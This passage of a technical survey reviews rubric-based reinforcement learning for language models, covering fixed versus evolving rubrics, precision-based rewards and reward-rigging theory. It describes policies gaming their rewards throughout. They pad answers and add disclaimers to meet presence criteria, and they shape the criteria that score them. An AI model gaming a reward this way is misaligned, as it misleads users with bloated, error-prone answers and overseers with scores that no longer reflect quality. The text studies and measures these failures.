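Mahmoud and colleagues trace this pattern to the content of the rubrics. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but cannot list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5 per cent, while for fault criteria the figure fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer.

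The policy cannot see the rubric when it answers, and many criteria seem hard to guess from the question. The original model met about 25 per cent of the medical rubrics by weight when given only the question, but about 75 per cent when given the criteria as well. Training never brought a policy given only the question close to 75 per cent. Such a policy can raise its expected reward by mentioning anything that might be in the rubric. Suppose an extra sentence has a one in ten chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 per cent of the total weight, and a one in five chance of being false. Adding it raises the expected reward by half a percentage point, and an error lowers the reward only if some criterion covers it.

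Answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared successive versions of the policy on the same prompt, the versions that met more presence criteria also made more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims had almost no relation to the number of presence criteria met, but even if that proportion stays the same, an answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error. If 5 per cent of claims are false and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 64 per cent in an answer with 20 claims and 92 per cent in an answer with 50.

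These are correlations from one training run per combination of subject and judge, so they don't prove that the balance of criteria caused the decline. The judges without rubrics also had criteria. Their instructions listed the five qualities in the table, two of which count against padding, and required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5 per cent of the weight concerns faults. Excluding ties, judges with those rubrics preferred the trained policy on 68 per cent of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model on 57 per cent.

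### Criteria from the policy's own answers

Rezaei and colleagues try to fill the gaps during training by comparing the current policy's answers with a control model's and drawing new criteria from the differences. They start with human-written rubrics for 1,500 everyday prompts and 1,864 expert ones. Before each update, the rubric writer compares eight pairs of answers to each prompt. It may use only differences it can see in the answers, and they instruct it to write criteria that separate helpful answers from "those gaming the system". After duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria are added to the original rubric. Some of them supply the missing penalties, such as one for listing too many things.

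On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, training with the human-written rubrics alone raised the win rate from 30.0 to 46.4 per cent. Adding criteria during training raised it to 55.0 per cent when the control was the previous version of the policy, and to 54.0 per cent when it was the original model. Writing the new criteria from single answers instead of pairs raised it to only 48.1 per cent, so the contrast between answers seems to matter. The gains over the fixed rubrics were smaller on other tests, at about 4 points on Arena-Hard, which also tests open-ended answers, and 2 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

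AlpacaEval also has a win rate that adjusts for length. Training on the fixed rubrics did not improve this rate, which went from 28.2 to 28.0 per cent. This fits the finding of Mahmoud and colleagues that policies trained on fixed rubrics mostly learn to write more. The added criteria raised the adjusted rate to 30.4 or 31.5 per cent, depending on the control model, an improvement of about 2 to 4 points instead of 8.

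*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches for material on each question and writes a permanent set of criteria from what it finds. During training, it reads a batch of the policy's reports and their sources, then adds criteria for new strengths and faults. It can catch, for example, reports that copy sources word for word to make their citations look accurate. To limit the number of added criteria, the system keeps those on which the reports' scores vary most.

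In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request, for a survey of research on retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. They deliberately started with a poor rubric, whose only criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some of the model's answers unexpectedly contained Python code, which this criterion did not discourage. In a second run, the rubric writer could add criteria. After seeing the code, it added one that penalised it, and code became less common in the answers.

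Hardly anyone would think to ban Python from a literature survey in advance, but a more ordinary criterion, such as "reads as a survey paper throughout", might have caught the same fault. The experiment shows that a writer who reads the answers can catch a fault nobody foresaw, but a rubric with one criterion can't show how often a careful rubric would miss something important.

The main experiment used a much better starting point. Adding criteria during training raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with using the permanent criteria alone, and the advantage grew as training went on. In a separate, shorter test, fixed rubrics based on search results beat fixed rubrics from the model's memory by about 1 point. Better research before training can therefore supply some of what a fixed rubric lacks.

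A fixed rubric can also become less useful during training, even if its criteria are correct. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes rubrics that are too strict early in training, when nearly every answer fails, and too easy later, when nearly every answer passes. In both cases, the scores don't separate better answers from worse ones. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes an automated process that used a fixed rubric to revise the software controlling an AI agent. As the revisions continued, the rubric covered fewer and fewer of the agent's remaining failures.

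*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of updating rubrics for video scripts that replaces a criterion only when all eight of the policy's current scripts get full marks on it. Replacing such criteria with ones about flaws in the current scripts raised the average score from 72.0 to 75.8 out of 100, while replacing them with ones about desirable qualities raised it to 74.0. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, most human raters preferred the script from the flaw-focused method in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13.

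But when Tian and colleagues adapted the method of Shao and colleagues to the same task, it scored 70.4, slightly below the fixed rubrics. This is only one adaptation, and the method was not designed for this task. Still, the method could cause trouble because after each update it removes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same score, even if they all failed. If every answer to the rice question recommended the counter, a newly added criterion against recommending it would disappear after one update. Tian and colleagues keep criteria that every answer fails.

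### Criteria from better models' answers

Methods that read the policy's answers also give the policy some influence over its own reward. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using answers from stronger models to refine the criteria before training. It uses excellent answers because of a mathematical argument that errors in scoring them matter most.

Suppose we rank all the answers that the original model might give to a prompt from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The rubric produces its own ranking, u, and q(u) is the true rank of the answer that the rubric places at u. A standard result gives the policy that best balances a high reward against staying close to the original model. On average, its answers have the true rank:

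$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The parameter β controls how strongly training keeps the policy near the original model. Because of the exponential term, answers near the top of the rubric's ranking count far more than the rest. If β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers make up 63 per cent of the trained policy's output, and the bottom half less than 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward must above all distinguish excellent answers from great ones.

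Putting numbers into the formula supports part of this conclusion. At a β of 0.1, a perfect ranking gives an average true rank of 0.90. Reversing the order within the worst tenth of answers makes no visible difference, and reversing it within the best tenth lowers the average only to 0.89. At a β of 0.02, which restrains the model much less, reversing the order within the best tenth lowers the average from 0.98 to 0.92. But if the rubric swaps the best and worst tenths, the average at a β of 0.1 falls to 0.33, well below the original model's 0.5. So confusing excellent answers with great ones does some harm, especially in long training, but giving top marks to a bad answer does far more.

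To refine a rubric, Zhang and colleagues collect answers from other models and score them with the current criteria. A language model then compares the two highest-scoring answers and writes criteria that separate them. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the model added a requirement to mention urgent imaging. Repeating the process focuses the search for criteria on the best available answers. The table shows how often the resulting policies beat a stronger version of the same model, and how often the rubrics picked the better of two good answers, counting ties as errors.

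| Answers used to refine the rubric | Health: policy's win rate | Finance: policy's win rate | Rubric's accuracy on good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair from a great model | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers from varied models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

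Rubrics written from better answers were better, even though none of those answers came from the policy itself. The policy trained on prompt-only rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse, while the one trained on the most refined rubrics kept its gains for much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and decided the win rates. This was deliberate, to keep differences in taste out of the comparison, but it could favour the refined rubrics. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the score there rose from 30.0 to 35.1.

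This approach can miss many of the policy's faults because excellent answers don't contain them. When Zhang and colleagues classified the changes to their health rubrics, they found that penalties and prohibitions came more often from the good model's answers than from the great model's. A strong model is unlikely to put stray Python in a literature survey, so comparing two of its surveys would not lead anyone to forbid it.

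### Changing the formula instead of the criteria

Some remedies leave the rubric as it is. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers on a random selection of the criteria at each step, which makes the reward harder to exploit. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, go further and change what the reward measures. They point out that the usual formula measures only recall, the share of the rubric that an answer covers. They add a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and needed to meet a criterion. In its simplest form, their reward is:

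$$r=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is precision and R is recall. An answer scores 0.38 if it covers 80 per cent of the rubric but only a quarter of its sentences are correct and necessary. An answer that covers 70 per cent of the rubric with 90 per cent precision scores 0.79.

Ryu and colleagues compared several rewards using the same collection of medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues had used.

| Reward | Win rate against the original model | Average length in characters |
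|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Fixed rubric plus two general criteria, on necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rezaei and colleagues' method | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Fixed rubric with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding two general criteria, one against padding and one against error, hardly helped, probably because they carry little weight in a long list. Measuring precision helped a great deal, and it required no new criteria and no comparison of the policy's answers. If the main problem with a fixed rubric is that it fails to penalise padding and mistakes, a developer can apparently fix much of that before training.

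The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because the win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which penalize padding heavily. When they switched to instructions from Rezaei and colleagues, the win rate of one variant of their own method rose from 20.7 to 88.6 per cent. They did not retest the method of Rezaei and colleagues under those instructions, so it may trail by much less than the table suggests. The 78.4 per cent preference for the original model that Mahmoud and colleagues found is uncertain for the same reason.

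Precision also makes some omissions from the rubric more harmful. A sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion in the rubric. If the rubric for the rice question has no criterion about rice already left out all night, a sentence telling the user to throw it away lowers the score. Under the ordinary formula, the policy would have no reason to include that advice, but with precision in the reward, it has a reason to leave it out.

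## What changes when the model in training can influence its own criteria?

With a fixed rubric, a policy can raise its reward only by changing its answers. Training tries to increase the average reward:

$$V(\pi,R_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y;R_0)\big]$$

Here π is the policy, R_0 is the fixed rubric, and r(x,y;R_0) is the score that answer y to prompt x receives under it. If a writer reads a batch of the policy's answers, Y, before composing the rubric, the average reward becomes:

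$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y;R(Y))\big]$$

The answer y is one of the batch, so the policy's answers now affect the reward in two ways. The rubric scores them, and they help determine what the rubric contains.

### Better answers or different criteria

Suppose training takes the policy from π_0 to π_1 while the rubric changes from R_0 to R_1. The gain in reward has two parts:

$$V(\pi_1,R_1)-V(\pi_0,R_0)=\underbrace{V(\pi_1,R_0)-V(\pi_0,R_0)}_{\text{improvement under the old criteria}}+\underbrace{V(\pi_1,R_1)-V(\pi_1,R_0)}_{\text{change of criteria}}$$

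Under the original three criteria, the four rice answers score 0.65 for A (short and safe), 0.35 for B (long and dangerous), 0.15 for C (short and dangerous) and 0.85 for D (long and safe). A policy that writes all four equally often averages 0.50. Suppose B and D both use headings, and a writer who reads the batch replaces "is concise" with "uses clear headings", weighted as important (0.7). The scores become 0.42 for A, 0.58 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D.

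If training on this rubric leads the policy to write only B and D, in equal numbers, its average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.79. The new answers average 0.60 under the old criteria, so 0.10 of the gain is improvement by those criteria and 0.19 comes from changing them. As before, half the answers recommend leaving rice on the counter.

How much of the gain counts as improvement depends on the order of the calculation. The original mix of answers also averages 0.50 under the new rubric, so someone who compared both policies under that rubric would count all of the gain as improvement.

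Changing the criteria can also correct them. If the writer had instead kept the three original criteria and added "avoids recommending the counter overnight" at a weight of 0.9, the mix of B and D would average 0.57. The second part of the gain would be −0.03, even though this rubric is better than the original. The sign of the second part therefore doesn't show whether the new criteria are good.

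Training can reinforce this second part even if the policy has no plan to influence the rubric. GRPO increases the probability of answers that score above the batch's average, whatever the reason for their scores. Switching from the original rubric to the one with headings changes A's adjusted value from +0.56 to −0.23 and B's from −0.56 to +0.23. B's headings helped produce a criterion that B meets, and the update then makes everything in B more likely, including the dangerous advice.

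GRPO standardises scores within each batch, so the model gains nothing by making the rubric more lenient overall. An answer is still reinforced when the new criteria favour it over the rest of the batch. Saving new criteria for later batches also breaks the immediate link between an answer and the criterion it inspired, but if that criterion rewards headings, later answers with headings will still benefit.

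### Errors that both answers share

Criteria drawn from the differences between two answers can miss an error that both contain, as in the earlier comparison of rice answers B and C. Even if the writer in Jia and colleagues' system included a safety criterion, the verdict on it would be 0, because both answers give the same dangerous advice.

Two answers are more likely to share a mistake when they come from one policy. Suppose two unrelated models each make a certain mistake in 20 per cent of their answers. If their mistakes are independent, both answers will contain it in 4 per cent of pairs. A single policy might instead always make the mistake on 20 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. Both answers would then contain it in 20 per cent of pairs, and no pair would contain it in only one answer.

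A fixed criterion against the error would not help at first, because a criterion that every answer in the batch fails has no effect under GRPO. Once the policy happened to write a correct answer, that answer would get a higher reward than the others. A model that writes criteria by comparing answers would also have to recognise that the correct one was better. If it makes the same mistake as the policy, it might penalise a warning about the counter as unnecessary detail.

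The separate checks that Jia and colleagues add to the reward can catch an error that every answer shares, but only if a program or a known solution can detect it.

Sometimes the answers are too similar for any rubric to separate. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to follow complex instructions. Fixed rubrics gave an average score of 50.5 on their tests, and adding criteria aimed at the policy's current weaknesses raised it only to 51.0. In their own method, a larger model compares two of the policy's answers and, if it finds no difference in quality, adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. This raised the average to 52.0.

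These differences are small, and the reported error estimates cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. The method also depends on the larger model detecting what is wrong. If it misses an error in both answers, it will treat the prompt as too easy and make the prompt harder, leaving the error in place.

### Preferences that go in circles

A system that chooses new weights for every pair of answers can also produce contradictory verdicts. Suppose a judge scores three answers on safety, completeness and clarity, in that order. Answer E gets (3, 2, 1), F gets (2, 1, 3) and G gets (1, 3, 2). If the system decides each pair by the criterion with the largest difference, F beats E on clarity, G beats F on completeness, and E beats G on safety.

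| Comparison | Safety | Completeness | Clarity | Largest difference decides | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E against F | +1 | +1 | −2 | F wins | tie |
| F against G | +1 | −2 | +1 | G wins | tie |
| G against E | −2 | +1 | +1 | E wins | tie |

F beats E, G beats F, and E beats G, so no answer is best. With fixed equal weights, each answer scores 6, so all three tie.

A less extreme rule has the same effect. If the writer weights each criterion by the size of the difference, Jia and colleagues' formula gives E a score of (1 + 1 − 4)/4, or −0.5, against F. The loser also scores −0.5 in the other two comparisons.

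The circle matters in training because the system's anchor is a random answer from the batch. Suppose a policy writes E 80 per cent of the time and F and G 10 per cent each. The anchor is usually E, so F has an average score of 0.35, E has 0 and G has −0.35. Training therefore makes F more common. Once F dominates, G scores highest, and once G dominates, E does. The policy could keep beating its recent answers and still end up where it started.

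This example shows that adaptive weights can produce a circle, but not how often they do in practice. A guideline that ranked the criteria in the same order for every pair would prevent such circles. This system's guideline has rules about weights and priorities, but it lets the writer adapt them to each pair.

### Rigging a reward

Reinforcement learning researchers studied a more general version of this problem before rubrics became common. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns what its reward should be while already trying to earn it. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

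They call the learning process uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's experience merely provides evidence about those facts:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

In this formula R is a possible reward function, h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and μ is a way the world might be. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, which means that no policy can change the expected result of learning. If R̄_h is the average reward function that the agent adopts after history h, then

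$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\bar{R}_h$$

must be the same for every policy π. (The full definition applies the condition from every point in the history.) The parents' answers determine which conditions hold.

| What the parents would say | Type of learning | What the child controls |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Nothing: either parent reveals the same fact |
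| Each independently, with banker and doctor equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Which parent decides, but not the odds |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | The career itself |

In the third case, a child seeking the highest reward asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever career follows. Asking the mother is now worse by the standards of either career, but the child still does it because the reward is 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

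An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap its goal for its opponent's. A white win and a black win are still equally likely to be its goal, but the agent should swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

The paper also reports tests of simple agents that learn by trial and error in a small grid. When both parents would have said "doctor", the standard agent learned not to ask them, simply because not asking had brought it more reward. It stayed undecided and went for the banker's money, which gave it a reward of 4.9 by its own measure. By the standard the parents would have set, it scored −0.1, while an agent that went straight for the doctor's stethoscope scored 0.9.

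A rubric system is usually riggable in this sense if the rubric writer reads the policy's answers, because a policy that uses headings will tend to get different criteria from one that doesn't. But a riggable system isn't necessarily harmful. The rubric writer in Shao and colleagues' system added a penalty for Python code only because the policy had put code in a literature survey, and that influence was useful.

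Armstrong and colleagues propose removing the agent's influence by using the reward it would have learned under some default policy. For rubrics, this could mean writing criteria only from the original model's answers. The trained policy could not shape those criteria, but the criteria would also miss any fault that appeared during training. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, noting that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

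### When the criteria stop changing

A developer might hope that the criteria and the policy will eventually stop changing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when this happens for predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce would leave it unchanged, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible error once its own effects are included.

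They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature x, equal to 1 or −1, affects the chance of heads, and so does the forecast itself. The forecaster predicts ½ + θx, and the true chance is ½ + μx + εθx, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable and optimal values of θ are:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

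Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A forecaster who starts with θ at 0 and keeps retraining moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. At 0.25 the forecasts match the true chances exactly, but the optimal value is about 0.33, because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, if we rated rubric criteria by how reliably a judge could apply them, we might favour those that push the policy towards answers that are easy to grade.

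Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a minimum curvature) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. They also construct cases in which retraining never converges. In one, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0. A rubric writer could cause similar swings by asking for brevity whenever most answers are long and for more detail whenever most are short.

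Their theory also limits how far a stable point can be from an optimal one under certain conditions, but a stable point can still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest error, after accounting for the model's effect on the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that retraining may also reach different stable points from different starting points. For example, one stable point could be a rubric that rewards headings and a policy that always uses them, and another could be a rubric that rewards brevity and a policy that writes two sentences.

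The convergence theorem gives little reason to expect convergence with rubrics. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's three assumptions fails. Changing one word of a rubric can reverse many verdicts, so there is no reason to expect verdicts to change smoothly as the rubric changes. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but a policy retains behavior it learned under earlier rubrics.

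### Systems that train the writer too

Both Rezaei and colleagues and Shao and colleagues use rubric writers that read the policy's answers, but training does not change these writers. Three systems from 2026 train the writer as well: *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues), the separate but similarly named *EvoRubrics*, and *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues).

| | Guan and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *EvoRubrics* |
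|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | The policy itself | The policy itself | The same base model, with separately trained added weights |
| What the writer reads | Prompt, current answers and earlier criteria | Prompt only | Prompt only |
| What earns the writer a reward | Valid criteria that separate the answers and agree with other rubrics | A wide gap between the scores of two of the policy's own answers | Varied criteria that separate the answers, resemble a reference rubric and help to improve answers |
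| What stays fixed | Judge, validity checker and a base rubric | Judge | Judge and reference rubric |

In the second and third systems, the writer doesn't read the policy's answers when it writes a rubric, but they influence it through its training. None of the three systems rewards the writer for giving the policy high scores. A rubric that gave every answer full marks wouldn't distinguish between them, so leniency would bring the writer little reward. But the writer can get as much reward for distinguishing answers by their headings as by their accuracy, unless another part of the reward or a safeguard prevents it.

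*EvoRubrics* calls its training adversarial because the writer looks for criteria on which the policy's answers still differ, while the policy learns to satisfy them. The reference rubric provides an outside standard. The writer's criteria must resemble it, and answers revised with their help must score better under it. In a variant without the reference rubric, the revised answers only have to score better under the writer's own criteria. This could reward the writer for any requirement that is easy to meet in a revision, whether or not it matters.

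The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. All the scores are percentages except those for MT-Bench, which are out of 10.

| Policy | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench, all constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
| Trained with fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
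| Evolving criteria with reference rubric | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |
| Evolving criteria without reference rubric | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |

Without the reference rubric, the policy improved on HealthBench, whose easier cases supplied the training prompts, but fell well below the original model on the other three tests. The decline is consistent with the policy and the writer drifting together towards a narrow standard, but it doesn't establish that the policy's influence was the cause. The policy trained with fixed rubrics, which it could not influence, declined on the same tests, and some of the decline happened during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The paper mentions shared biases only as a potential risk. The comparison is good evidence that the reference rubric helps, though each result comes from a single run.

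### Labels made from the policy's own answers

Li and colleagues use no outside preference labels or reference rubrics. They alternate between 50 steps of training the policy and 50 steps of training the writer, and create the writer's preference pairs in three ways:

1. The policy's current answer counts as better than one from an earlier stage of training.
2. The policy guesses which question an answer was meant to address, then answers its guess. The original answer counts as better than the new one.
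3. The policy answers once with a generated rubric in view and once without. The answer written with the rubric counts as better.

The first method assumes that training has improved the policy. If the policy has mainly learned to write longer answers, a criterion that favours length will match the labels and earn the writer a reward. The third method is even more circular. If the rubric favours headings, the answer written with it will probably have them, and the writer then learns from the label that headings are a sign of quality.

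The trained rubrics also contain more of the model's own conclusions. The share of criteria that contain a specific expected value rose from 6.9 to 19.3 per cent. One prompt asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained writer's criteria included correct formulas and a correct method, among other things, while the trained writer put 80 per cent of the weight on the answer being 144. This value is correct, and including it lets a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters check the answer easily. If the model were wrong about such a value, it could make the same mistake in both its answer and the criterion, and the judge would reward the wrong answer.

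The reported results show no general collapse. The policy averaged 69.3 per cent across twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5 when the untrained model wrote the rubrics and 66.7 when GPT-4.1 did. Eleven of the benchmarks have checkable answers or instructions, so a policy could not do well on them merely by satisfying its own rubric. Two coding tests account for the whole lead over the untrained writer. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test, the policy scored 42.2, below the 45.9 achieved with the untrained model's rubrics and the 45.5 achieved with GPT-4.1's. Criteria can drift most on open-ended tasks, so this result deserves more weight than it gets in the average, although it is only one test.

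Training the writer first and then freezing it gave an average of 68.3 at best, about one point below the 69.3 from letting the writer and policy develop together. It is unclear which pairs produced the higher score. According to the method description, the default setup mixes all three kinds, but the comparison of design choices lists 69.3 for the first kind alone and 67.8 for the mixture.

The criteria do seem to capture something more general than the habits of one policy. Li and colleagues froze the trained rubric writer and used it to train two other models, which averaged 65.2 and 46.9 per cent, compared with 64.4 and 45.7 using GPT-4.1's rubrics. On medical questions, the writer's rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics about which of two answers was better 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for GPT-4.1's. Both figures are closer to chance than to full agreement, which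 may be partly because the judge was small.

### Evidence of drift

Guan and colleagues give the model in training the most direct influence and use the most safeguards. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, reads them, and proposes four rubrics, each with new criteria. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria it classifies as false, redundant or unsupported by the task. A separate frozen judge scores the answers. The model in training also receives more reward for a rubric that ranks the answers much as the other three do, though Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. All four rubrics come from one model and may share its mistakes.

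Half the system's design therefore depends on the current policy, but the policy's reward always includes its score under a fixed base rubric. This score partly measures improvement under the old criteria. During training on medical prompts, it rose higher than it did for a policy trained on the base rubric alone, so new criteria can't explain the whole gain. But because the base rubric was part of the reward, some of the increase could still come from reward hacking.

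The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3 on five outside benchmarks, compared with 52.9 for the model trained with fixed rubrics and 53.2 for the one trained with evolving rubrics from a separate, untrained writer. In a blind comparison on 50 medical prompts, human annotators preferred its answers on 42 per cent of prompts and those of the model with the separate writer on 28 per cent. Its answers won mainly on conciseness and relevance, but lost slightly more often than they won on completeness.

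Some of the new criteria are clearly useful. For a question about storing insulin, the base rubric gave a general limit of 28 days at room temperature. After reading the answers, the model added that the limit depends on the type of insulin and can be as long as 56 days.

The system also provides the closest thing to a measurement of drift. Three annotators examined the saved criteria for 20 medical prompts after each pass through the training data and counted the invalid ones.

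| Invalid criteria after each pass | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model with validity checker | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| 14B model with validity checker | 1.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 8B model without validity checker | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

Without the checker, the number of invalid criteria rose from 18 to 75. The most common fault at the end was a conflict with medical facts. These criteria probably harmed the policy, since the one trained without the checker scored 47.8 on a Chinese medical benchmark, below the untrained model's 49.3. It still improved on HealthBench, from 34.2 to 43.1, so relying on that benchmark alone would have hidden the problem. With the checker, invalid criteria rose only from 2 to 8, too few to conclude much about the trend.

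The audit found that the criteria got worse, but it doesn't show that the policy's answers caused this. The writer was changing too, and it may have run out of obvious valid criteria and turned to worse ones. The system also removes a saved criterion once every answer satisfies it, so sound requirements may disappear as the policy learns to meet them, while false ones remain. There is some experimental evidence that bad criteria cause harm in these systems, but the claim that a policy's influence over its criteria causes such harm still rests on argument.

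To test whether a policy's answers bias the rubric in its favor, researchers could have the same frozen writer produce one rubric from the original model's answers and another from the trained policy's answers to the same prompts. They could then score new answers from both models with each rubric and have experts grade those answers independently. If the rubric based on the trained policy's answers gave that policy a larger advantage than the experts did, and the other rubric did not, the policy's influence on the rubric would be the likely cause.

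## Which checks can make a fitted criterion an independent test?

A criterion written to explain a known preference is likely to agree with it, so an independent test needs something the criterion's writer did not use, such as a new answer, an expert's rubric, or a judge that plays no part in training. Researchers have tried several such checks, but rarely on pair-conditioned rubrics.

### New answers, swapped labels and old criteria

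The most direct check is to score new answers to the same prompt. The consistency filter in *CDRRM* only re-judges the pair that produced the rubric. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that condenses a set of preferences into a short list of principles, also tests each principle on the labels it came from. A developer could instead set aside some labelled answers before anyone writes the rubric. On the rice question, answers C (short and dangerous) and D (long and safe) would be enough to show that "is concise" is a bad criterion, because it favors C.

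The main cost of testing a rubric on held-out answers is labeling them. If a collection has only two answers per prompt, the developer must sample more and pay someone to compare them. If the developer revises the rubric after seeing the results, the rubric is then fitted to those answers too, unless a method such as Thresholdout limits what the results reveal. None of the three label-aware systems described earlier requires a rubric to pass this check before accepting it.

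Criteria shared across prompts are easier to test, because they can be tested on pairs from other prompts. *Support Vector Rubrics* tests its criteria this way on every new pair, since it picks them from a bank before reading the answers. *PReMISE* (2026) audits shared rubrics by cross-validation, fitting weights to the criteria on some labelled pairs and testing them on others. Twenty criteria that an earlier system had derived from preferences predicted about 64 per cent of labels, averaged over four collections. In one collection, each criterion applied to only 3 per cent of prompts on average, so even a sound criterion may decide very few comparisons.

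Swapping the label is a check that requires no new answers. The developer gives the rubric writer the same pair of answers twice, once with the true label and once with the opposite one. A rubric passes if it leads the judge to the verdict its writer was given. Suppose 90 of 100 rubrics written from true labels pass, and 84 of 100 written from swapped labels do. If valid rubrics pass at the first rate, irrelevant ones pass at the second, and half of all rubrics are irrelevant, a pass raises the chance that a rubric is valid from 50 to only 52 per cent. If only 20 of the swapped-label rubrics passed, the chance would rise to 82 per cent.

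The estimate would be rough because a losing answer can have merits. A writer told that rice answer B won might require advice on reheating, which is a sound criterion even though the verdict is wrong. Comparing the two lists of criteria would help. If the writer includes "gives a safe time limit" under both labels, it probably didn't choose that criterion to suit the verdict.

This check adds one call to the writer and one to the judge for each pair, but it has only been proposed for rubric writers. The closest evidence is from Tapwal and colleagues, who found that the judges they studied often changed their verdicts to match a label. In the more susceptible models, explanations followed even placebo labels about as closely as true or false ones.

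If the criteria change during training, a developer can also freeze an earlier copy and score new answers with it. If the reward rises while the score on the frozen criteria stays flat, that would suggest the criteria have shifted to favour what the policy already produces. This check takes one more round of judging. Guan and colleagues tracked the score on their fixed base rubric, but that rubric was part of the reward, so training also pushed the policy to satisfy it. A cleaner test would keep the frozen criteria out of the reward, though this is still a proposal. Old criteria can't detect faults that nobody foresaw, such as Python code in a literature survey, so a low score on them would be a reason to read the answers, not proof that the new criteria are worse.

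### Does the verdict depend on the answer?

All these checks rely on a judge, whose verdicts may depend surprisingly little on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the answer. They used criteria that clinicians had written for HealthBench. On criteria held back for testing, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which of four models had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on passes and failures, so guessing would give 0.5.

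On its own, this is weak evidence of a fault. Some requirements are harder to meet than others, and the wording often reveals which. For example, few answers will state an exact dose, while most will recommend seeing a doctor.

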